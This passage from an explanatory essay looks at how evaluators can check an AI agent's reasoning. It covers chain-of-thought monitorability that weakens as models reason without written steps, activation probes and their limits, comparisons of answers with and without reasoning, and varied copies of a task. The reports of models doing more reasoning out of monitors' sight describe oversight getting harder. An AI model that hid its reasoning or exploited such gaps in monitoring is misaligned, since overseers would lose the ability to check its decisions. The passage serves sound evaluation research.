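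The method requires a person to first review which records count as evidence for each kind of task. Its larger limitation is that pure deliberation leaves little to check, and an advisor that calls no tools leaves no evidence to score. As with OverclaimBench's count of opened files, an agent that opens the right log but misunderstands the right line could get full marks for evidence.

### An agent that reasons without writing

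Evaluators have the least evidence when an agent reasons without writing anything down, and this may be becoming more common. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

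Probes can recover some of what the text leaves out. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect from a model's activations when it had settled on its answer. On maths problems, the probe responded within two sentences of that point in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 62% of Gemma's. A similar probe might show that an agent had settled on the retry path before it wrote anything.

But a probe detects only the distinctions it was trained to detect. One trained to distinguish "retry path" from "database" would not show that the agent had also considered the network. A probe can also pick up information that is present in the model but plays no part in the decision, so researchers need an intervention like Esakkiraja's to test whether the agent uses it. Even that test can't show whether the agent had good grounds for favouring the retry path. Outsiders can't probe a closed model because they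 have no access to its activations.

Evaluators can also vary how much computation a model does and compare the results. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with meaningless filler, and someone with access to a looped model could vary the number of loops. This estimates how much the extra computation helps, as switching written reasoning on and off does, but it doesn't show what the model computed or whether the inference was sound.

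Comparisons of this kind can put a minimum on how often the written text mattered. If a model solves 90% of tasks with written reasoning and 70% when it has to answer immediately, the writing must have made the difference on at least 20% of tasks. If its successor solves 95% and 85%, the minimum drops to 10%, and we can be less certain that a randomly chosen trace was necessary. The true minimum could be lower, because part of the gap may come from the model's lack of practice at answering immediately.

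An outsider who can see neither the agent's activations nor its reasoning text can still vary the task. For example, they can give the agent two copies of the login project with the same bug report. In one copy the retry path never refreshes the token, while in the other it does and the fault is in the database. An agent that blames the retry path in both copies isn't using the evidence in the code. If it reliably names the right fault in each, the difference between the copies must have influenced its decision, even if it never mentioned that difference.
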